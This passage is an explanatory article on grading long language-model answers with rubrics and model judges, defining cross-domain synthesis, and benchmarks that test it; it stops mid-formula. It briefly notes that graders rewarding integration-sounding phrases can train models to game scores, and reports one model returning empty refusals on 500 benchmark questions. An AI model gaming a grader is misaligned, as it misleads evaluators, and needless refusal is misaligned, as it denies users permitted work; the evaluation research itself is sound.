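# Cross-domain synthesis as a criterion for judging language-model answers

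## How long answers from language models are graded

A language model can answer a research question with a report of several thousand words. To compare models, evaluators have to score these reports, and some give marks for cross-domain synthesis, which means combining knowledge from two or more fields so that the conclusion depends on the combination. Suppose a city council asks whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones within five years. The answer depends on public finance and also on electrical engineering, because the local grid limits how many buses a depot can charge overnight. A report can cover both subjects correctly without combining them into a usable plan.

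Many of these reports come from deep-research systems, language models that search many sources and write a long report from them. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes their design as a loop. The system sends a query to a search engine, gets a list of titles, addresses and snippets, opens pages and adds their contents to a pool of evidence. It repeats this until it has enough evidence, then writes the report from it.

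### Why there is no answer key

A program can grade the answer to a short factual question, such as what year a treaty took effect, by comparing it with an answer key. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) classes tests of this sort as closed-ended and criticises them for ignoring the report itself. The bus question is open-ended, so two excellent reports on it may recommend different timetables, draw on different cities and have hardly a sentence in common.

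An older automatic method compared an answer's wording with that of a reference answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) considered such measures ineffective for open questions, most of which have no reference answer.

Experts are the obvious choice to read and grade the reports, and evaluators still check other methods against expert assessments. But ten systems answering a hundred questions produce a thousand reports, and specialists are expensive. Zheng and colleagues therefore tried using strong language models as graders, known as judges. A judge receives the answer and instructions for grading it. Under the definition in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), its output can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence.

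### Scales, comparisons and rubrics

The simplest grading instruction is to give the answer one overall rating. A judge prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, then requires a single whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. Other scales run from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10, sometimes with a description of each level. In *DR³-Eval* (2026), a 5 means incomplete coverage and superficial analysis, and a 10 means publication-ready work with "innovative insights". The prompt also includes an instruction not to cluster scores in a narrow range. This is a sensible precaution because judges can settle on one label, such as 3 out of 5 (Rao and Callison-Burch, *Autorubric*, 2026).

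A holistic score also doesn't show why an answer received it. A 6 might mean sharp analysis with large gaps, or complete coverage with no analysis. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that single scores compress many qualities into one coarse signal, which gives a developer little idea what to fix.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie, instead of scoring each on a scale. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like model responses are in 47 languages, judges were up to 18% more accurate at identifying the preferred response when they saw responses side by side than when they scored each alone. Comparing every pair takes much more work as systems are added, though, because ten systems make 45 pairs and twenty make 190.

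Asking a judge to choose between two answers can also produce a winner when their separate scores barely differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (2025), to grade the same answers both individually and in pairs. When scored individually, the answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10 with one judge and 0.36 with the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. The same judges still picked winners when asked to choose, and on many questions they changed their pick when the comparison was run again.

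A rubric divides the overall judgment into a written list of criteria, often weighted. The grader judges each criterion separately, either as met or not met or on a short scale. Rubrics came to this field from education, where they let different teachers mark the same essay by the same standard. Good rubrics take a lot of work to write. Chen and colleagues cite HealthBench, a test of medical conversations for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. Because of the work involved, many evaluators now let language models draft the list.

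### One grading run, step by step

Take the bus question again. An evaluator sends the prompt to a deep-research system and gets a report back. Before grading starts, it makes sense to remove anything that identifies the system. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), for example, the judge does not see the model's name or configuration. The rubric goes with the question, so every system faces the same criteria. Rubrics in that study had between 16 and 77 criteria per task, slightly over half of them about factual accuracy. Three are enough to show the arithmetic:

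| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Weight × verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the purchase price and running cost of an electric bus, with a source | 5 | met (1) | 5 |
| Uses the depot's charging capacity to set the pace of purchases | 3 | not met (0) | 0 |
| Claims that electric buses need no new depot equipment | −2 | met (1) | −2 |

The third criterion describes a fault, so its weight is negative. Marking it "met" means that the report contains the false claim.

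The judge receives the prompt, the report and the criteria, and returns a verdict on each criterion, often with a short reason. Rao and Callison-Burch send each criterion in a separate request so that a good impression on one does not influence the verdict on the next, while the judge in the *LLM Council* study gets the whole list at once. Under the rules of *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks, the judge accepts equivalent wording and approximate numbers where the criterion allows them.

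Then comes the total. The common formula, which Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, apply to deep-research reports, is:

S = (sum of w × v) / (sum of the positive w)

S is the answer's score, w is a criterion's weight, and v is the verdict on that criterion (1 if met, 0 if not). The numerator adds w × v over all criteria, and the denominator adds w over only those with a positive weight. For the bus report, the numerator is 5 × 1 + 3 × 0 + (−2) × 1 = 3 and the denominator is 5 + 3 = 8, so S = 3/8 = 0.375, or 37.5 on a scale of 100.

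*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) explains why the denominator excludes negative weights. The best a report can do on a fault is avoid it, which adds nothing to the numerator. A flawless bus report therefore earns 8 out of 8, a score of 1.

The second criterion asks for synthesis. Had the report met it, the numerator would be 6 and the score 0.75, twice as high, even with the false claim still in place. In a short rubric, one verdict can change the score that much, and the evaluator chose this criterion's weight of 3.

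Details vary between benchmarks. Some allow a partial verdict of 0.5, which would give the bus report 4.5/8, or about 0.56. One of the tests in *Dr.Credit* (2026) uses five levels from 0 to 1. A report that meets only the false-claim criterion scores −2/8, or −0.25. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* keeps such negative totals, while Rao and Callison-Burch raise them to zero. Evaluators usually average the task scores to get a benchmark score. *LifeSearch* counts every task equally however many criteria it has, so if the weights are the same, a synthesis criterion counts for more in a task with a shorter rubric.

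### How evaluators measure agreement

A score is only as good as the verdicts in it. To test a judge, evaluators have an expert rule on the same criteria and then compare the two sets of verdicts. Suppose the comparison covers ten criteria:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert: met** | 7 | 1 |
| **Expert: not met** | 1 | 1 |

Percentage agreement is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the expert match, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. It is simple to read but can easily be inflated, since a judge that marked everything as met without looking at the report would also agree with this expert 80% of the time.

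Kappa, a statistic introduced by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for that. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* gives the formula as κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_c is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, both graders mark 80% of the criteria as met. If they did so at random, both would choose "met" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both "not met" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so p_c is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. The judge that marks everything as met gets 0, which means its agreement is no better than chance. Perfect agreement is 1.

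Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely in practice. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges grade the same reports from three deep-research systems, the judges matched on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. McHugh, in a 2012 guide to kappa for medical researchers, cites a laboratory study with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of only 0.555. Both kappas count as "moderate" on a common scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. McHugh considers any kappa below 0.60 inadequate, but also doubts kappa's assumption that graders guess, and recommends reporting both statistics.

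Correlation, which is used for scores rather than verdicts, measures whether two graders' scores rise and fall together, from −1 for exactly opposite to 1 for perfectly in step. If an expert gives three reports 3, 5 and 7 points and a judge gives them 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is 1, even though the judge scored every report 2 points higher. *Reliability and measurement error*, a textbook chapter, therefore calls correlation "useless for assessing systematic error". Spearman's version uses only the rank order of the scores. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, on 100 chatbot conversations, the judge's scores were on average 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, but their Spearman correlation was still 0.81. A judge like that may be good enough to rank systems, but it is a poor guide to whether any one report meets a fixed standard.

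Macro F1 measures how well the judge's verdicts match the expert's, which are taken as correct. It is calculated from a separate F1 score for each type of verdict. For "met", precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the expert confirms, and recall is the share of the expert's "met" verdicts that the judge also gives. Both are 7 out of 8 in the table. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.875. For "not met", precision and recall are both 1 out of 2, so F1 is 0.5. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two scores, about 0.69. For the judge that marks everything as met, it falls to 0.44 because the F1 for "not met" is 0. Macro F1 is useful when most criteria get the same verdict, because it gives the rare verdict equal weight.

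### Why evaluators want a criterion for synthesis

A report advising a council on electric buses could contain no false claims and still give bad advice. It could state the correct price and, four pages later, the depot's correct charging capacity, then recommend buying forty buses in the first year because the budget allows forty, although the depot can charge only fifteen. The council would then own twenty-five buses that it could not run. A rubric that checked only the price and the charging capacity would give this report full marks.

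In research questions, the decisive fact is often in one field and the decision in another. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* identifies reconciling sources, rather than looking up facts, as the main challenge for deep-research systems. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) similarly distinguishes systems that find the correct source and extract an answer from more advanced ones that combine mixed evidence and handle conflicts in it. Several evaluators have written a criterion for this difference. The version that Sharma and colleagues use rewards connecting information "rather than merely listing facts".

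Cross-domain synthesis is harder to check than a fact such as a price, because the grader has only the text to go on. A writer can easily add a sentence like "given the limits of the local grid, the city should phase its purchases" to a report whose timetable ignores the grid. A hurried grader, human or machine, might well give it the mark. Such mistakes can affect training as well as league tables, because developers also use rubric scores to select training examples and as rewards, as *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) notes. If graders reward the sentence without checking the timetable, training will produce more such sentences. Anyone who relies on a high synthesis score therefore needs to know whether it reflects better reasoning or only text that looks integrated.

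## What counts as combining fields of knowledge

Long before language models wrote reports, university teachers had to judge whether essays by students on interdisciplinary degrees combined several subjects or only mentioned them. Boix Mansilla (2005), an education researcher at Harvard, analysed 50 faculty interviews and found that teachers struggled to name what they were looking for. Some spoke of the moment "when it all clicks together". They often graded qualities that any essay can have, such as clear presentation, a logical argument and the student's effort.

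### A definition from education

*Targeted Assessment Rubric* (Boix Mansilla, Dawes Duraisingh and colleagues, 2009), written for teachers, defines interdisciplinary understanding as the ability to integrate the knowledge and ways of thinking of two or more disciplines to reach a "cognitive advancement" that one discipline alone would have been unlikely or unable to produce. The advancement can be an explanation, a solution to a problem or a product.

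Under this definition, integration is useful only for what it achieves. Boix Mansilla's earlier paper illustrates this with autism. Psychologists use the concept of "theory of mind", a person's grasp of what other people believe and intend, to describe patterns in an autistic child's behaviour. Those patterns give neurologists categories to work with when they study the brain. Each field changes what the other can do. The US National Academy of Sciences' 2005 definition, quoted in *Measuring qualities needed for interdisciplinary work*, similarly includes solving problems "beyond the scope of a single discipline".

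Both definitions describe what people do, but someone grading an answer has only the text. For a text, the equivalent requirement is that its conclusion depends on combining the fields. O'Rourke, Crowley and Gonnerman (2016), in *On the Nature of Cross-Disciplinary Integration*, treat integration as a general process of combining things, with details that depend on the setting, so a grader needs more specific guidance on what to look for.

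Boix Mansilla and colleagues grade interdisciplinary papers with a rubric of ten judgments, grouped into four dimensions. For each judgment, the grader places the paper on one of four levels: naïve (1), novice (2), apprentice (3) or master (4). The table paraphrases two of the levels.

| Dimension | What the grader looks for | Novice | Master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposefulness | A problem that calls for several disciplines, in writing that suits its readers | The purpose may not need more than one discipline | The paper explains why its purpose needs several |
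| Disciplinary grounding | Correct use of each field's knowledge and methods | Textbook versions of ideas, with some misconceptions | A well-organised network of ideas and examples |
| Integration | Relevant fields, connected and balanced, that advance the reader's understanding | Ideas side by side, with no coherent whole | A well-made connection that the paper fully exploits |
| Critical awareness | The limits of each field and of the paper itself | Names the fields but hardly discusses their limits | Shows how the fields support or challenge one another |

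A naïve paper relies on common sense and has no disciplines to connect. An apprentice paper makes a valid connection but misses some obvious chances to use it.

The levels can differ within one paper. A student, Rebecca, asked whether Marx's classless society was possible. She found reasons to doubt it in sociobiology and economics, but drew from sociology the idea that ideology could partly overcome biological impulses. She came to favour a competitive society that supports people at a biological disadvantage. The researchers placed her use of "classless society" as a bridging concept at master level and her reflection on her own approach between novice and apprentice.

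### Mechanical integration

The novice level describes the kind of writing that could most easily fool a grader. According to Boix Mansilla and colleagues, a novice may write an interdisciplinary paper for its own sake rather than to understand a problem. The linking language is "mechanistic and pro forma". The paper may give each discipline equal space even if some matter more than others. The researchers also observe that students quite often say how they will combine the disciplines and then never do it.

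A grader who counted fields, headings and linking phrases would give a lot of credit to a paper that covers several fields without combining them. Equal space for each field is a particularly misleading sign, because a good paper can rely mainly on one discipline and use others to support it if its purpose requires that.

Boix Mansilla and colleagues' rubric gives some credit for mechanical integration. One of its criteria is whether combining disciplines added anything to a paper's conclusion. A paper that uses the "language of integration" mechanically reaches level 2 on this criterion, one level above a paper whose connections have nothing to do with its purpose. This makes sense for a teacher, since a student who is trying to connect subjects has made progress. But if the same levels became points on a benchmark, a language model could earn a point just by using the language of integration.

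### How well the rubric worked

The researchers tested the rubric on 84 student essays from Miami University in Ohio. Interdisciplinary students in their first, second and final years wrote 64 of them, and the other 20 were final-year honours projects from single-subject programmes. An assistant removed the students' names. The researchers revised the rubric while scoring the first 40 essays, and two of them then scored the remaining 44 independently. The two raters chose exactly the same level in 83.5% of judgments.

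The agreement figure is not corrected for chance. The raters had also written the rubric and settled their early disagreements together, so the figure is weak evidence of how consistently a newcomer would apply the rubric.

The most useful result is that the honours projects averaged slightly higher than the final-year interdisciplinary projects for disciplinary grounding (3.30 against 3.03) but much lower for integration (1.75 against 2.70). The integration score therefore measured something other than subject knowledge or good writing. This was a fairly easy test, though, because nobody had asked the honours students to integrate anything, and noticing that integration is absent is easier than telling real integration from an imitation.

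Longer essays also tended to score higher for integration (a correlation of 0.42), and the interdisciplinary students' essays averaged about 4 pages in the first year, 13 in the second and 83 in the last. Year of study still predicted the scores after the researchers adjusted for length. But the three groups' page counts hardly overlapped, so it is difficult to separate the effects of education and length statistically.

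The rubric did less well in the natural sciences. *Crossing Boundaries* (Tripp, Voronoff and Shortlidge, 2020) tested it on science students, and a follow-up, *From Theory to Practice* (Tripp and Shortlidge, 2020), reports that disciplinary grounding passed the validity tests but integration and critical awareness failed. Tripp and Shortlidge then wrote a new rubric, but the integration criteria in its first version led many students simply to list disciplines. One student recommended a team of surveyors to monitor erosion, soil specialists and engineers to survey the ground, and researchers to study remedies, without explaining what any of them needed from the others.

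Tripp and Shortlidge then changed the criterion to require an explanation of how each discipline's contribution would be useful to the others. The essays that followed had much richer connections. Students saw the criteria before they wrote, so the new wording may have improved the essays as well as the measurement. Instructors with no training in the new rubric scored a fifth of their students' essays and reached a kappa of 0.67 with one of its designers, above McHugh's minimum of 0.60. That figure is for the whole rubric, and agreement on integration alone may have been lower.

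### Presenting and connecting

The American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) draws the line more briefly. AAC&U's *Integrative Learning VALUE Rubric* has a row called "Connections to Discipline" with four levels:

1. When prompted, the student presents examples, facts or theories from more than one field or perspective.
2. When prompted, the student connects them.
3. The student connects them independently.
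4. The student independently makes a whole out of the parts, or draws conclusions by combining them.

The important step here is from presenting to connecting, and drawing conclusions from a combination comes close to the definition of synthesis. But the rubric's levels also depend on whether the student needed a prompt, which makes sense when a teacher is following someone's development. AAC&U originally designed the rubric for collections of student work and intends it for evaluating learning across an institution, not for grading. It is an awkward fit for a single answer from a language model. If the question mentions engineering and economics, even an excellent answer has connected them "when prompted". The words "or perspective" could also cover two schools of thought within one field.

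### Three answers about a sea wall

A made-up example helps to distinguish synthesis from answers that only resemble it. A coastal town has 100 houses at risk of flooding and asks whether to build a sea wall or buy out the owners.

Answer A uses only engineering, and uses it correctly. It works out how high the wall must be and what foundations it needs, estimates a 0.5% chance each year that a storm will overtop the wall, and recommends building it.

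Answer B has a paragraph each on engineering, economics and ethics, joined by phrases such as "building on these technical considerations" and "viewed through an ethical lens". It wrongly claims that a wall designed for a once-in-200-years storm cannot be overtopped for 200 years, when such a storm can come in any year. It ends by recommending "a balanced, phased strategy", which doesn't follow from any of the three paragraphs.

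Answer C starts from the same 0.5% estimate and adds a point from economics: a wall makes the land behind it more attractive, so people will build there. It forecasts that the 100 houses will become 300. If a flood does $200,000 of damage to each house, the expected damage in a year is 0.005 × 100 × $200,000 = $100,000 now, and three times as much after the new building. Counting only the cost of each project, spread over its lifetime, and the expected flood damage, the comparison is:

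| Cost per year | Wall, 100 houses | Wall, 300 houses | Buyout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | $500,000 | $500,000 | $650,000 |
| Expected flood damage | $100,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Total | $600,000 | $800,000 | $650,000 |

The wall costs less than the buyout only if nobody moves in behind it, so answer C recommends the buyout. It covers fewer fields than answer B because it doesn't discuss ethics, but it is the only one of the three that combines any.

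### What synthesis is not

Coverage measures how much an answer mentions, so B, with three fields, scores higher than C, with two. A rubric about connections can also end up rewarding quantity. GVSU (2025), a Michigan university's rubric inspired by AAC&U's, separates its levels by whether the student connects "most", "some" or "few" of the examples, facts or theories. Under that wording, one decisive connection could score lower than several trivial ones.

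Answer B juxtaposes fields without integrating them, because none of its paragraphs affects the others. Writers on interdisciplinary research commonly draw this distinction. Holbrook (2013), in *What is Interdisciplinary Communication*, contrasts the "mere juxtaposition" of disciplines with their integration, and Klein (2022) lists juxtaposing, sequencing and coordinating as marks of multidisciplinary work, separately from integrating and blending. Wolfe and Haynes (2003), in *Interdisciplinary Writing Assessment Profiles*, give the example of a paper on a piece of music that analyses the lyrics with psychoanalysis and the chords with mathematics. Each analysis could be excellent without affecting the other.

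Wolfe and Haynes, who later worked on the 2009 rubric, scored the use of several disciplines separately from their integration. Of ten final-year interdisciplinary projects, three got the lowest possible score for integration, but only one did for using several disciplines. The sample is tiny, but the scores fit the idea that using several fields is easier than combining them.

Combining several sources from one field is a different skill from combining fields. Suppose three engineering studies give different odds of overtopping, and an answer shows that they used different storm records. That is good analysis, and a criterion for connecting information might rightly reward it, but it involves only one field. A summary of the three studies would be weaker because it adds no analysis.

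The boundary between fields isn't always obvious. Wolfe and Haynes suggest looking at which sources specialists normally use. By this standard, an educational psychologist who cites both psychology and educational theory is still working within one field, but citing literary criticism would go outside it. An answer's topic is a poor guide, because an answer could use only cost-benefit analysis to discuss whether it is fair to move elderly residents. *Challenges facing interdisciplinary researchers* classes research that applies one discipline's methods to a topic outside it as cross-disciplinary, and says that it involves no integration.

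Answering a question can also require a chain of facts from different subjects. To find the budget of the university where the designer of the town's wall studied, a system has to look up the designer, then the university, then the budget. It uses each fact only to find the next one, so the engineering and the finance never affect each other. In answer C, by contrast, the economic forecast changes what the engineering estimate means for the town.

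An analogy can help integrate fields, and Boix Mansilla and colleagues list it as an example of an integrative device. But it has to bring something useful from one field to the other. Calling the wall "a seat belt for the town" may make a paragraph livelier, but the council learns nothing about floods from it.

A synthesis doesn't have to be novel, though good ones are sometimes surprising. Planners may already know the point about building behind walls, but answer C would still be a synthesis. Wolfe and Haynes tie synthesis closely to novelty. Their category for a new overall understanding credits only things like new metaphors, new models or new uses of old ones, and a paper with none of these cannot score above 3 out of 7 for integration. In the 2009 rubric, a master-level integration *may* lead to novel insights but doesn't have to. The 2009 rule is better for practical questions because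 a council needs a sound recommendation more than an original one.

### The dependence test

A reader can apply this definition by removing one field's contribution from the answer, leaving everything else in place, and checking whether the remaining reasons still support the same conclusion. The reader then restores that contribution and repeats the check for the next field. If at least two fields are each needed to support the conclusion, it depends on their combination.

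The idea that assessors should ask what would be lost without a particular perspective goes back to Boix Mansilla's 2005 paper. She applies this question to a thesis by Yohko Murakami, a Stanford student who compared how young children in Japan and the United States judge the expertise of adults teaching them new words. Murakami studied words such as "know", "think" and "guess", which signal how certain a speaker is. Without linguistics, she would have had no workable way to compare the two languages. Without anthropology, she could not have explained the cultural differences she found, and without psychology the study would have missed its purpose.

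Answer A fails the test because it draws on only one field. Removing any paragraph from answer B would leave its conclusion, "a balanced, phased strategy", equally well supported. In answer C, removing the economics leaves 100 houses behind the wall, which changes the recommendation from the buyout to the wall. Removing the engineering leaves no estimate of flood damage, so the two options can't be compared.

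To apply the test, the grader needs to know enough about the subject to follow the reasoning. A phrase such as "given these economic realities" in answer B would be no better evidence of combining fields than the added sentence about the local grid was in the bus report.

The grader should also treat any conditions, amounts and level of confidence as part of the conclusion, along with the choice itself. Each extra house behind the wall adds $1,000 a year in expected damage, so the wall stays cheaper until there are 150 houses. If the economic forecast had been 120 houses, the recommendation would have been the wall with or without the forecast. But a good answer would then have said "build the wall, and don't allow more than 150 houses behind it", and that condition depends on the economics.

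Sometimes two fields independently support the same recommendation. If the sand is too soft for a wall and the town can't afford one, either reason is enough to recommend against building it, so removing one doesn't change the recommendation. An answer that gives both reasons therefore fails the test for synthesis, which seems right if it only lists them. But if it also presents their agreement as strengthening the case, its level of confidence depends on both.

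### Hard cases

Suppose another answer recommends a wall in front of most of the houses on the grounds that it will protect those beyond its end, just as vaccinating most people can protect the rest. The recommendation depends on the immunology, so the answer passes the test. But it is wrong, because floodwater doesn't spread from house to house like an infection, and a wall can even worsen erosion on the unprotected shore next to it.

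The test can show that a conclusion depends on a combination, but not that the combination is sound. A grader has to check that separately, as Boix Mansilla and colleagues do when they score disciplinary grounding alongside integration. Wolfe and Haynes also separate the two, crediting a novel metaphor under integration and penalising a false analogy under critical argumentation. The vaccine answer might therefore gain marks for integration and lose them for argumentation, whereas if synthesis were the only criterion, it might gain marks without losing any.

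Other questions hardly need a second field. If the town asks how deep the foundations must go to stop the sea washing out the ground beneath them, an engineer can answer, and a paragraph on ethics would be padding. An answer that considers two approaches and rejects one is harder to classify. Crowley and Hubbs (2020) ask whether such a "winner take all" result counts as integration, and admit they have no well-developed answer.

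The dependence test gives a partial answer. Suppose the land behind the wall is a nature reserve where nobody may build. It is useful for an answer to explain why the economic forecast doesn't apply, but its recommendation then rests on the engineering. If the law against building is also one of its reasons, the conclusion may still depend on law and engineering together. Otherwise there is no synthesis, but the answer may still be excellent, and it would be a mistake to mark it down for that. Tripp and Shortlidge acknowledge that some problems call for less integration than others, which is a good reason to decide whether a question needs a synthesis criterion before grading any answers to it.

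An answer can also integrate fields without saying so. For example, a reply to the town might read: "Buy the houses. Put up a wall and there will be three hundred of them in twenty years, and the storm that gets over it will flood the lot." This reply names no discipline and uses no linking phrases, but its recommendation rests on the same two ideas as answer C's. AAC&U notes that in fields such as accounting, engineering and chemistry, integration may be embedded in the work and less evident.

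A grader who looks for labels will miss synthesis that the writer doesn't announce. Wolfe and Haynes give credit for several parts of integration only when the writer is explicit, for instance in stating that the approach is interdisciplinary and justifying it. They tell graders to withhold credit when in doubt, which helps graders agree but favours writers who describe their own method. The short reply would also score poorly on critical awareness in the 2009 rubric, which covers explicit discussion of what each discipline contributes.

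If an answer says only "Buy the houses", a grader can't tell whether it came from the same reasoning or from a coin toss. This is why Boix Mansilla wants students to make their thinking visible enough to assess. For the dependence test, an answer has to state the reasons that lead to its conclusion, but it doesn't have to name the fields they come from.

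## Testing integration with questions that need several disciplines

The dependence test requires a grader who can follow the reasoning in each answer. Some evaluators avoid this requirement by writing questions that a model should be able to answer correctly only by using several fields, and then checking only the final answer.

An evaluator could turn the sea wall example into such a question by supplying the storm records, the wall's height and cost, the damage a flood does to each house, and figures on how much people built behind similar walls. The model would then be asked what the wall will cost the town per year once the new houses are up. A model that gets the engineering right but ignores the economics will answer $600,000, and one that uses both will answer $800,000. A program can grade the answer by checking the number, so phrases that merely link the disciplines earn no credit.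 Asking the model to choose between the wall and a buyout would be a weaker test, because it could guess correctly half the time.

### Many subjects, one at a time

A test can cover many fields without requiring a model to combine them. *R-Bench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,094 text questions in 108 subjects, drawing on courses at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It assigns each question to one department and one subject, such as number theory or inorganic chemistry, so a model can do well by knowing number theory for one question and chemistry for the next. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, scored 69.0%, a now-dated result that measures breadth.

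Some of the subjects mix fields. Chemical reaction kinetics, for example, needs both chemistry and mathematics. But the labels don't record this, so nobody can use them to compare questions that need one field with questions that need two.

### Adding fields one by one

Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *XDomainBench*, vary the number of fields deliberately. They start from pools of existing questions in 20 fields, including physics, law, music and sport, and use them to build 8,598 dialogues of about six questions each. A dialogue draws on one, two, three or four fields. The method has four main steps:

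1. A program converts the questions in each field into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, averages them, and finds the fields that lie closest together. This gave 24 pairs, 10 sets of three and 8 sets of four.
2. A language model writes a question with a target mix, such as 55% mathematics and 45% physics.
3. Three language models estimate the mix that the question actually needs. A program combines their estimates with keyword matches and a measure of similarity to each field, and rejects the question if the result is too far from the target.
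4. People check the results. Six PhD students read half of the dataset and found problems in 0.4% of it.

Choosing neighbouring fields keeps the questions realistic, but it produces pairs such as economics and finance, which many people would treat as one field. The third step is weaker than the dependence test because a question can contain the vocabulary of two fields and need only one of them. Its limit is also loose. On the scale that Gong and colleagues use, the estimated mix may be up to 0.30 from the target, so a question meant to be half biology and half medicine would pass even if it were all biology, which is a distance of 0.22. Most questions came much closer to their targets, with an average distance of 0.118.

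The main score is recall, the share of the words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. A dialogue counts as successful if its average recall is at least 50%. The table gives averages on questions with fixed answers for six large models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

| Fields in the dialogue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful dialogues | 38.7% | 28.1% | 26.7% | 27.1% |
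| Recall | 28.8% | 25.8% | 22.5% | 18.2% |

Gong and colleagues say the decline accelerates as more fields are added. Recall does fall faster each time, by 3.0, 3.3 and then 4.3 points, but 10.6 points of the success rate's 11.6-point drop occur between one field and two. Matching words is a crude way to grade, but judges who scored the meaning of the answers found a similar decline across all the models, from 37.1% with one field to 26.8% with four.

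A dialogue also gives a model more ways to fail than a single question does, because each answer becomes part of the context for the next. Gong and colleagues label three kinds of failure:

- **Error accumulation:** performance falls at some point and stays low.
- **Reasoning break:** performance drops suddenly.
- **Domain confusion:** the model relies on a different mix of fields from the one the question needs.

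Rules detect these failures from the scores, unreadable outputs and the estimated mix of fields, with a judge's help where necessary. Dialogues that began with hard questions were prone to error accumulation, and a sudden jump in difficulty tended to cause a reasoning break. Only domain confusion is specific to combining fields, since error accumulation and reasoning breaks could also happen in a long conversation about chemistry alone.

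To remove the effect of the dialogue, Gong and colleagues looked only at first questions and compared each combined question with the single-field questions it drew on. For pairs of fields, average recall was 19.6% on the separate questions and 16.3% on the combined ones. Some pairs had higher recall on the combined questions, such as biology with medicine, which rose from 34.1% to 48.6%. In such pairs, knowledge of one field may help with the other, or the combined questions may be easier.

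### Newer models and laboratory questions

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had scientists write questions about real experiments for *Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE), then labelled the disciplines involved. SEE has 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science, with images such as spectra and microscope pictures. The labels cover these three disciplines and 17 subfields.

Han and colleagues tested 28 models, many of them current. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 54.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.7%. The averages for all 28 models were:

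| Questions | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One main discipline | 602 | 38.6% |
| More than one main discipline | 514 | 32.0% |
| 1 subfield label | 96 | 39.5% |
| 2 subfield labels | 416 | 39.3% |
| 3 subfield labels | 458 | 32.7% |
| 4 subfield labels | 137 | 30.5% |
| 5 subfield labels | 9 | 42.1% |

Average scores are 6.6 points lower on questions that cross disciplines. The drop comes with the third subfield label. Going from one label to two makes almost no difference, which is odd if combining areas of knowledge is hard in itself. Han and colleagues caution that the number of labels doesn't isolate difficulty.

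The two groups of questions also differ in subject. Of the 514 that cross disciplines, 346 combine chemistry with materials science, while only 13 in the whole benchmark are about materials science alone. If materials questions are hard in themselves, the cross-discipline average will be low whether or not models struggle to combine fields. Even Gemini 4 Argon scored 61.7% in organic chemistry but only 46.8% in organic and polymer materials.

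In the published averages, models scored 35.6% on the 732 questions that involve chemistry (equivalent to 260.6 correct answers) and 32.0% on the 514 cross-discipline questions (164.5). All but one of the cross-discipline questions involve chemistry, so the difference of about 96 correct answers comes almost entirely from the 219 questions on chemistry alone, which gives an accuracy of about 44% on those questions. A similar subtraction gives about 36% for the other single-discipline questions, nearly all of which are biology. The cross-discipline average is 12 points below chemistry alone but only 4 points below the other single-discipline questions. The headline gap of 6.6 points therefore depends heavily on the benchmark's mix of questions.

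Coding agents, which write and run programs to complete a task, show a gap in the same direction. In *NatureBench* (2026), ten agents tried to match the best published results from papers in the Nature family of journals. Their median score was −0.13 on 75 single-discipline tasks and −0.21 on 15 tasks that crossed disciplines, where a negative score means falling short of the published result. Nine of the ten agents did worse on the cross-disciplinary tasks, but they all faced the same 15, so a few unusually hard ones could produce the whole difference.

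### What else could lower the score

Questions that need several fields may be harder for reasons unrelated to combining them. Gong and colleagues estimate difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average for first questions rises from 0.39 with one field to 0.55 with four. They attribute the rise to combining fields, but it could equally be that a language model told to fit four fields into one question writes about more obscure topics. To separate these explanations, an evaluator would have to compare questions whose parts are equally hard.

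A model may also fail because it lacks one piece of knowledge. Han and colleagues let eleven models search the web, and ten of them also run code. All eleven scored higher than they had without tools, although differences in how the models were run may have contributed. Han and colleagues traced 706 corrected answers to specific tool uses, and in 48.2% of these cases the tool had retrieved a fact. The models in those cases could use the fact once they had it, so their original failures are poor evidence of weak integration.

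In SEE, a model can also fail before it reasons across fields. Misreading an image was typically the most common primary cause of error, and the median share across models was 33.4% of classified errors. Some models also left questions unanswered. Claude Opus 5.5 returned empty refusals on 500 questions, and each counted as wrong.

### Testing the parts separately

An evaluator can account for weakness in individual disciplines by testing each one separately. Suppose a model estimates the odds of flooding correctly for 80% of towns and forecasts new building correctly for 80%. If the errors are independent, it will get both right for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of towns. If it gives the correct total cost for only 50%, those errors don't explain the 14-point difference.

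*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) uses this calculation for pairs of school mathematics problems in which the second needs the answer to the first:

Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂

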